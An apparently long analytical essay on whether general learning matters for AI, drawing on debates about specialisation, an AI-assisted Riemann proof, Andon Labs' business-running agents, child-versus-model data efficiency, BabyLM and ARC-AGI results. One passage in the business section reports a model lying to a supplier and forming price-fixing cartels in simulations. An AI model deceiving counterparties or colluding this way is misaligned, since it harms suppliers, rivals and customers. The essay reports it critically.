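Drexler's plan still needs general learning, but places it in the development process as a whole instead of in a single product. He wrote that meeting the demand for new services requires "a general ability to expand the scope of available competencies", and that "comprehensive" in his model means much the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence. His disagreement with Ngo is therefore largely about how fast that process can fill a gap, and how much data it needs. If millions of customers will use a service, a month of development is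 easily justified. But a chief executive with a week to answer a takeover bid can't wait a month, and there may be no data on similar bids. Existing services for law, forecasting and negotiation could all advise on the bid, but something would have to combine their advice in a new situation, which takes generalisation.

Many AI products still look like the services Drexler described, such as a coding assistant or a translator, but the same general model may be behind several of them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post written more than four years after his report, argues that he neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. After reading the report, the writer had pictured a new model trained from scratch for every task in the economy, though Drexler may not have meant that. Drexler has since observed that general ability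 makes it easier to fill specialised roles.

### Are people general learners at all?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a longtime critic of language models. They argue that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world. Walking feels easy and chess feels hard because only walking mattered to our ancestors, yet chess is much easier for a computer. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a modern program. On this view, people think of themselves as general because they don't notice the tasks they can't do.

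Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible tasks.

That is true, but Ngo's argument doesn't depend on what share of possible tasks people can handle. It requires only that they do well at work evolution never prepared them for, as Carlsen does. Chess played no part in human evolution, yet he learned to play it better than any other person. Programs play even better, but that shows a limit on how well people perform, not on what they can learn.

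The paper's case for specialisation is that a system that spreads limited capacity over many tasks has less for each, and that learning one task can make it worse at another. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. The paper concludes that such a system should not also do unrelated tasks such as folding laundry. It cites the No Free Lunch theorems in support, but these don't rule out one learner that is good at everything people care about. The argument from limited capacity is better, though how much it matters depends on how scarce capacity is. The paper accepts that a broad model might keep up with specialists by developing specialised parts.

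Goldfeder and colleagues retain fast adaptation from the idea of general intelligence. They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the ability to learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but reject his use of the word "general" and his view that progress should be judged against human intelligence.

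They also reject the aim of one model that does everything, and the idea that a single architecture will be enough. They say the brain is a system of systems, so rapid adaptation will probably need several kinds of model working together. They still agree with Ngo that learning new tasks quickly matters most.

### What a complete set of skills would leave out

A forum essay, *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?*, proposes a "subtraction test". If we had every specific capability that people hope for from artificial general intelligence, perhaps spread over many narrow models, but lacked "generality", would we be missing anything of value? The essay suggests that we might not. People who want generality cite adaptability, transfer or the ability to solve many problems, and the essay treats each of these as one or more specific capabilities.

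An AI trained only on a list of particular tasks would lack the ability to do tasks that nobody foresaw. An AI agent that managed a café in Stockholm in 2026 met a small one. The Hebrew news report *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, from ynet, explains that almost any business step in Sweden requires a person to identify themselves through an app called BankID, which is tied to a personal identity number. The agent had no such number and had to find ways around the problem. Someone listing the skills of a café manager would probably have included pricing and ordering, but not running the business without BankID.

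The essay anticipates this answer and replies that it supports adaptability, which may differ from generality. It points out that bacteria are the most adaptable organisms we know of but not the most general. But bacteria adapt as populations, over many generations, while huge numbers of them die. That resembles task-based training with plentiful data, and it doesn't help with a decision that someone has to make only once. If the list of skills includes learning unfamiliar tasks quickly, the test hasn't removed what Ngo considers valuable.

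The essay compares two systems. System A has 1,000 skills and no transfer between them. System B has 100, but can extend them to fields slightly beyond what it knows. The essay argues that B's value depends on whether it can repeat this, using each new field to reach the next. If each of B's skills, including the new ones, led to one more skill a year, B would have 800 after three years and 1,600 after four. If this stopped after the first year, B would have only 200, far fewer than A. Which case is closer to real models depends on how much transfer researchers measure between fields.

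### Mathematics

Ngo's guess that AI might succeed at mathematics fairly early looks right. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report, the work began in earnest on October 6. A breakthrough came on November 15 from combining several existing methods, and a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis followed a day later. Alpöge chose the direction of the research, while Claude proposed important ideas for fitting the methods together. He said that Claude's abilities far exceeded his own in the final stage, and that he did not yet fully understand some of the methods, which lay outside his field.

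The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also ran independent checking programs. According to HeadTopics, one accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three. A program can correctly check a proof of the wrong statement, so Sutherland confirmed that the theorem was the real Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understands the proof yet.

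Ngo was less clearly right about how AI would come to solve hard mathematical problems. He had in mind systems trained specifically for mathematics, but Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers emails. It probably falls somewhere in the middle of his scale, since it had broad pretraining followed by a lot of practice on problems that a computer can mark. A general model also proved the Riemann hypothesis before any system built only for mathematics did, which is some evidence against the view that specialised systems will always do better.

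### AI agents in business

The best evidence on how well AI can manage a company comes from Andon Labs, a small company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, some of them simulated. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. It also has to deal with failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money in its account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In late 2025, Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, far more than any model then earned.

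In another version, models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round that summer in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The $63,000 estimate isn't a fair target for this round because it was for a machine without rivals.

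Andon Labs has also given agents real businesses to run. On April 1, 2026, it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and that Luna was given $100,000 in an account, a debit card and the instruction to build a profitable business. Luna chose the stock of books, candles, food and cards, and directed three human employees. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and people still handle the physical work and tasks such as permits.

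The shop has lost money, though accounts of how much differ. After four months, Entrepreneur reported that Luna was down $62,000. A month later etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report, said that just over $60,000 of the budget was left, a loss of nearly $40,000. One of them may have confused the money lost with the money remaining. etailment puts revenue at about $20,000 over the five months, or $4,000 a month, which is less than the rent alone. The AI cost about another $20,000. Many new shops lose money at first, and nobody ran an identical shop with a human manager for comparison, so it's hard to know how much of this was Luna's fault. Some of it probably was, since Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25 and approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close.

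For example, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna took no contractual action for months, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Luna recommended "parting ways" only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. The company's human staff then dismissed the employee. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that AI agents often fail to act unless someone prompts them. Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, according to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*, so this isn't evidence about the stronger models released later in the year.

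Luna wrote a sensible rule and applied it reasonably once someone told it to look, but it had failed to remember the rule at the right moment. That isn't clearly a failure of generalisation either, and better software around the model might fix part of it.

Some mistakes at the Stockholm café look more like poor generalisation. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, the agent there, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A model that knows a great deal about cooking should have been able to apply that knowledge to this kitchen.

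The café improved without a new theory of learning. ynet reports that Mona first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and spent about $38,000 while taking in $9,000. After Andon Labs switched it to GPT-5.5, Mona monitored the café's finances more closely and began to cut back orders. This is one café and one model change, but it suggests that ordinary progress reduces at least some of these errors.

### Why a proof may be easier than a shop

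Checking is probably a large part of the difference. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat an argument of LeCun's that language models are unreliable over long tasks because their errors accumulate. If a model makes a mistake with probability e at each step, its chance of completing n steps without one is

(1 − e)ⁿ

A system that makes one mistake per thousand steps on average has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, and a 0.7% chance of completing 5,000. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty step, and the model can try again. This is how a system that makes mistakes can produce a correct proof of 17 million lines. A shop has no such checker, so if a model orders 120 eggs for a shop with no stove, they will still be delivered.

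When answers are easy to check, it is also worthwhile to make many attempts. If each attempt at a proof had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would give about a 95% chance that at least one worked, and a program could discard the rest. A manager deciding whom to hire makes one choice and may not find out for months whether it was good. Easy checking helps in training too, because a computer can mark millions of proofs automatically, while nobody can rerun a company's year to see what a different decision would have done.

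Even when a business's results are easy to measure, they may be a bad guide to how well someone ran it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Petersson has said that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. Training on profit alone could therefore teach a model to do things that would get a real manager into serious trouble.

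Checking can't be the whole explanation. A simulated vending business has a clear score, and developers can run it as often as they like, yet in late 2025 models were far from the estimated good result. The real cases also differ in too many ways to compare cleanly. An expert mathematician guided Claude on a single problem for six weeks, while Luna had to keep track of a shop for months, often with nobody telling it what to look at next. Better memory or more initiative might have helped Luna as much as better generalisation.

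The trials also don't settle Ngo's prediction about management. He expected generalising systems to become capable managers before systems trained directly for the job. A general model did choose stock, recruit staff and keep a shop open, but at a loss, and running a large company is much harder. If developers now train agents on thousands of simulated businesses and those agents go on to run real ones well, the task-based approach will have gone further than Ngo expected. His prediction would look better if agents became good managers mainly through practice at other things, such as mathematics and programming.

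## Do people learn from less data and generalise better than today's models?

Sutskever's judgement that models generalise "dramatically" worse than people combines the claims that people need less data, are more reliable, and adapt better to new situations. The evidence is strongest for the first claim, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what is counted as data.

### Words heard and words read

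Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bigger is not always better* that a child in the United States hears fewer than 100 million words by the start of adolescence. Companies seldom publish how much text their newest models trained on, but Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At about 1.3 tokens to a word, that is roughly 11.5 trillion words, or about 115,000 times what the child heard.

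Other estimates change the ratio, but it remains large. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million words by age 13, which puts the ratio between about 58,000 and 230,000. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million words by college age, for a ratio of about 33,000. Even a person who read for ten hours a day at 250 words a minute would read only 1.1 billion words in 20 years.

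However, a child and Llama 3 don't learn the same things. Large models are trained on text in dozens of languages, and 17% of Llama 3's training data was computer code. A fairer comparison is how much text a model needs to learn something that children also learn, such as grammar. A common test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

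*Reading Without a Reader* reports that Pythia-160M, a small research model, scored 74% after about 230 billion words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that GPT-BERT, a model of similar size designed to learn from little text, scored 86% with 100 million words. Pythia may have learned most of its grammar long before the end of training, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much text the better design saved. It does show that a model can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

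### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly challenge, begun in 2023, to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. The Strict track allows 100 million words and Strict-Small allows 10 million. Entrants can use the organisers' collection, which includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, or assemble their own. GPT-BERT won the 2024 round. Since 2025, the total text used to train a model, counting repeats, can't exceed ten times the track's word limit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for the 2026 round, for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese.

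Progress has been uneven. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no new entry in the 2025 Strict track beat GPT-BERT. Many teams tried presenting text in a planned order, such as from simple to complex, but changes to the network or its training objective worked better.

In 2026 the leading Strict-Small entry came from Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give its overall score on the public leaderboard of 8 September as 42.25. This is an average of nine measures, two of which compare the model with human reading times and the order in which children learn words, so it doesn't mean that the model has mastered 42% of English. Scores on individual tests are easier to interpret. These are the ranges for the ten leaderboard entries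 that Yang and colleagues compare:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing | Ten entries, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 50 | 67.1 to 73.1 |
| Entity Tracking | Work out where things are after several moves | About 20, with five possible answers | 16.6 to 29.4 |
| GlobalPIQA | Judge everyday physical actions | 37.5 | 36.1 to 40.7 |

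These models have learned a fair amount of grammar but almost no physical common sense. Training them on ten times as much text improves their knowledge of the world only a little. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an entry that had the Strict track's highest score on a test of basic world knowledge, 59.54, where guessing gives 50.

Some of the gains also depend on larger models. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes the model that ranked first in the multilingual track when it was submitted. It scored 11 points above the baseline, partly because a large language model had summarised and translated its training text. A third of the training text for GPT-BERT's winning entry was also written by a larger model. The rules count only the words used to train the small model, not the far greater number used to train the larger one.

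Small models still fall short of people even in grammar. GPT-BERT scores 86% on BLiMP, close to the roughly 90% that individual people score, but Bazin and colleagues point out that people's combined answers reach 96%. Small models do much worse on constructions that are rare in speech to children. For example, to turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" and not the first. GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on questions of this kind, whatever amount of text they were trained on, up to the limit of 100 million words. Children have close to adult grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. They also hear each sentence once, whereas most BabyLM models are trained on the same text between three and ten times. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse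 than children at noticing when someone breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as being relevant.

### Children get better at learning words

Children may need less data partly because their learning speeds up. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children used between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

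tᵏ

where t is the child's age and k measures acceleration. If an hour of speech taught a child equally much at every age, k would be 1. Frank's estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3. With k at 11, the odds of saying a word rise about sevenfold between 20 and 24 months. With k at 1, they would rise by only a fifth.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found values of k near 1. The difference could come from growth in children's memory and processing speed, which has no equivalent in language models. Children also use words they know to work out new ones. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

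The estimates come from fitting a curve, not from an experiment. They also rely on parents' reports of what their children can say, so some of the acceleration may reflect better pronunciation. GPT-2 is also a 2019 design. Still, the estimates suggest that a learner could begin slowly and become efficient later, which matters for anyone looking for a single learning rule that is efficient from the start.

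### Sight, touch and conversation

Besides hearing words, children see what people are talking about, handle it, and get a response when they speak. If much of their learning comes from these experiences, comparing word counts alone makes children look more efficient than they are.

BabyLM has tested simple versions of two of these ingredients, and neither has closed the gap. In the track that pairs text with images, no 2024 entry beat the organisers' own models, and the only 2025 entry scored well below them. In the interaction track, a larger model gives feedback on what the small model writes. In the 2025 winning entry, the small model completed stories and the larger one graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that this approach still works less well than ordinary training on text. Both tests are poor substitutes for a child's surroundings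 and conversations with a parent, and the organisers accept that the image data they supplied may have held entrants back. However, children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be essential to learning a language from so few words.

Training on text also gives models one advantage over children. Wilcox and colleagues note that text is already divided into words, whereas a child has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound.

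In vision, machines have come closer to learning from as little data as children do. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network called BabyZWM on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, which is about three months of one child's waking life. The network is given one full frame and at most a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. To do this well, it has to learn how things look and how they move.

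The researchers then query the trained network by changing its input slightly. If they shift one small patch of a cup, the network predicts that the rest of the cup will move too, which reveals where the cup ends. BabyZWM judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, and its ability to separate objects from their surroundings rivalled that of several systems trained on human labels. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

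This is good evidence that a machine can learn basic vision from a child's amount of experience. But the researchers had to work out a procedure for getting each kind of answer from the network, and they compared the network mainly with other programs, not with children. Their test of physical understanding covers only very short events, so it doesn't show whether the network treats a hidden object as still existing.

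### StarCraft and driving

People look far more efficient than AI systems at learning games and driving, although the ratios are again uncertain. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, reached the top league in 2019. It first imitated records of human games, then practised against itself for the equivalent of about 60,000 years. A professional who has practised for 10,000 hours has played for just over one continuous year, so the ratio is about 50,000 to 1. But the 60,000 years is probably the combined total for many agents that trained against one another. DeepMind reported up to 200 years of play per agent for an early version, which would give a ratio of about 175 to 1.

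Sutskever repeated LeCun's remark that teenagers learn to drive after about ten hours of practice. Many US states require about 50 hours of supervised practice before a teenager can drive alone, but that is still very little. It is hard to give a comparable number for a self-driving car because developers combine recorded driving, simulation, maps and hand-written software.

The human figure of ten hours is also misleading, because a 16-year-old has already spent about 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and judging distances. The ten hours measure how quickly a person can adapt existing abilities to driving. Adapting a trained network to a new task would be a better comparison than training one from nothing.

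### What evolution supplies

Some of those existing abilities may come from evolution. Sutskever told Patel that evolution may have given people a small amount of the most useful information possible. He recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. BabyZWM weakens this example a little, since it learned a good deal about objects and depth from children's videos with only very general assumptions built in.

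People inherit little information through their genes compared with the text used to train a large language model. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry at most two bits, so it would fit into about 750 megabytes. Llama 3's training text would fill tens of terabytes. Evolution could have stored ways of learning and some useful predispositions in the genome, but it cannot have stored a vast collection of facts.

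Sutskever replied that evolution can't have prepared people for mathematics and programming, so they may have "just better machine learning, period". The word counts support part of this. Mathematicians aren't born knowing calculus, and they can't have read more than a tiny fraction of the text a language model is trained on.

Thalmann and Schulz offer some support for the counter-reply that these skills reuse older abilities. They argue that people do well at a new task when they can apply mental representations they already have, as when a flute player who can read notes learns the piano. A person learning a simple new rule can use a lifetime of experience to narrow down what it might be.

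How well people generalise can depend on whether the material fits their habits, which suggests that they don't simply have a better general method of learning. In an experiment that Thalmann and Schulz describe, people and rats learned to sort images into two categories. In one version a single feature decided the category, and in the other the learner had to weigh two features together. With enough training, people and rats learned both versions equally well. On new images, the rats did about as well in both versions, but people did much worse in the two-feature version. People strongly prefer simple rules, and that preference hurts them when no simple rule works.

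This is one narrow task, and it doesn't show that rats are better learners in general. But it fits the No Free Lunch results, because the leanings that let people learn quickly in some situations mislead them in others. People may learn mathematics from few examples partly because it is full of the short, explicit rules they prefer. If so, copying human learning would require finding the right leanings as well as an efficient method.

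### Practice at one thing rarely helps with another

Psychologists have had great difficulty finding far transfer, in which practice in one field improves performance in a distant one. People with more working memory, the ability to hold and use several pieces of information at once, also tend to reason better, so many researchers expected that training it would improve reasoning. Thalmann and Schulz report that people improve a lot at the exercises they practise but not at reasoning, and often not even at very similar memory exercises.

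Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found a similar pattern when they pooled studies of chess, music and working-memory training. Apparent benefits for schoolwork or general reasoning almost disappeared in studies where the comparison group also did an engaging activity.

So people resemble Sutskever's first student more than his comparison suggests. Someone who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours mostly becomes good at competitive programming. Training on contest problems doesn't give language models good judgement about software in general, but it would be unfair to count this as a special weakness of theirs.

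But far-transfer studies don't refute Sutskever's main claim. They test whether learning chess makes a child better at mathematics, while his claim is about how much practice a person needs to learn each of them. A person could learn both from very little data without either helping the other. The participants also start with years of varied experience, so a few weeks of chess may add little to what they already have. The studies do undermine the idea that people have one general ability that grows with practice at anything. If people have a better way of learning, they seem to be born with it or build it over a whole childhood.

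### Are people more reliable?

Sutskever called people's robustness "staggering", but he gave examples rather than measurements. His strongest example is probably the returning bug, since few programmers would restore an old mistake twice in a row. But people make other mistakes. Individual English speakers give the expected answer to only about nine in ten of BLiMP's questions about their own language. In another sorting experiment that Thalmann and Schulz cite, about a third of participants relied on a simple rule that was clearly wrong for the task. People also struggle to ignore a feature that used to matter.

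The same review describes a 2025 study in which models that handle both images and text did significantly worse than people at intuitive physics, logical reasoning and working out what others think. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. People are probably still more dependable in many ordinary situations, where they notice that something has gone wrong without being told. Sutskever explains this with the example of a learner driver, who has an inner sense of how well the drive is going. But the evidence here doesn't justify a general claim that people are more reliable, let alone an estimate of how much more.

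### Are people better with what is new?

Infants can learn abstract patterns by seven months. After hearing syllables in the order ga-ti-ga, they recognise the same pattern in syllables they have never heard. Thalmann and Schulz note that traditional neural networks could not generalise in this way, but that a 2023 network matched and sometimes outperformed people on similar problems. Some tests measure adaptation more directly. ARC-AGI-3, for example, counts the actions that people and models take to master unfamiliar games.

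The human advantage is clearest over longer periods, because people keep what they learn. AlphaStar did not continue to learn from its opponents once it was playing in public. Some leading players suspected that its results levelled off because each region's top league has only 200 members, who played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates why a program with fixed weights has an advantage in a short match but loses it to a person over a long series.

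A language model can also adapt from very little data within one session. It can use an invented word correctly after reading one definition, much as the preschooler does with "ibex". But Charpentier and colleagues cite research which found that the internal mechanisms behind this ability, called in-context learning, appear only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 2 to 4 billion words, or 20 to 40 times what a 13-year-old has heard.

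This gap is much smaller than 115,000, and developers have to supply the extra data only once per model, since every copy then has the ability. BabyLM's organisers met the same limit when they considered using plain prompts for the tests that involve further training. They kept the further training because they concluded that robust in-context learning doesn't develop from so little text.

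## How well do models handle problems unlike those they were trained on?

A model that learns an invented word from one definition has adapted to something new, but it already knew the rest of the language. Some tests try to make models rely much less on what they already know. The best known are the three ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs them. On the newest test, the best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November. The improvement is large and real, but it doesn't by itself show that models now generalise as well as people, because companies may also have prepared them for this kind of puzzle.

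### Puzzles on coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might reflect a shape or fill in an enclosed area. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to other puzzles helps little. The puzzles are designed to require only "core knowledge", such as a sense of basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle.

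For years, larger language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet said that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. o3 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI had also trained it on the test's public examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, reports that language models without such reasoning still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

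ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but each puzzle takes several steps of reasoning, and people need about five minutes on average. The best entry in that year's prize competition scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, most of the test's rules would be at least somewhat like something the model had practised. The paper's evidence comes from the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, but the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours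 ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training, though nobody outside Google can tell how much that raised its score.

### A game with no instructions

The foundation designed its third test partly to make such preparation harder. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it on March 25 as a collection of handmade games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the foundation made the other 110 harder and deliberately different from the public ones. It also checked that games weren't variations on one another, treating two as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

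The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, so knowing what a flower looks like doesn't help.

One public game has the label cd82. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives away enough of its rules to show what a player has to do:

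1. Press the keys and see what changes. One key turns a container, and another dips it or pours paint.
2. Connect the two effects. The way the container is facing determines where the paint goes.
3. Guess the goal, which is to reproduce a small target picture in the top left corner.
4. Plan the turns and pours that will copy the target, and correct the plan if the result looks wrong.

Games have several levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes complete it, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new rules.

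To set a human standard, the foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time, and kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level it ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses roughly the middle one as the baseline. A model that completes the level then scores

(baseline actions ÷ model's actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model gets 1%. If it needed 20, it gets 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises models that try everything until something works. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. A model gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, but its score for a game can't exceed 100%.

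Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A model that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40%. One that finished all five but took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. To save money, the foundation stops a model when it has used about five times the human number of actions on a level, so a completed level normally earns at least 4% of its possible score. A total below 1% therefore means that the model completed almost nothing.

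ARC Prize's statement that humans score 100% means that its testers, between them, solved every game. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% has therefore done better than a typical person.

### From under 1% to full marks in eight months

The launch announcement gave frontier AI's score as 0.26%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists four models' launch scores, the highest of which was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The baseline at that time was the second-best of the ten human players. The foundation later adopted the more lenient middle player, and the revised paper gives Claude Opus 4.6 the highest release score, 0.50%. Progress in the spring was slow. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, and Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5%. Then scores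 rose quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's own memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

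All these scores are from the 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The standard-harness scores from October and November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on December 4.

GPT-6 Astra also needed little experience of each game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It wrote logical rules describing how each game worked and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Its best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. With the standard harness, reasoning for longer made the run cheaper because the model solved games in fewer moves. It scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort, and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort.

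Within a session of these games, the best models now learn from as little experience as people do, or less. This doesn't count the enormous amount of training needed to make such a model, or the years of experience a human player brings with objects, pictures and probably other games.

### Models that stayed near zero

Many other models released that autumn got almost nowhere. They had done well on the older tests:

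| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15 | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | October 19 | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

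Inkling 2 Small is only two points behind the best models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but about 97 points behind on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If its puzzle score came from a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, you would expect it to do better on the games. Part of the gap may exist because the games also require exploring, remembering and guessing the goal. The scoring widens the gap too, since a model that gets stuck on the second level of every game will score close to zero however well it reasons about grids.

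Larger models seem to do better, but it isn't clear why. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model from September, scored 72.4%, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% nine days later. A larger model may be able to maintain a more complicated theory of the game. Companies may also spend more on training their larger models in long interactive tasks. A few expensive models can now learn new games as quickly as people, but most others can't.

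### Which aids are fair?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same weights, and only the harness differed. A harness sends the model each new screen, passes back its move, and determines what the model can still see of its earlier turns. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

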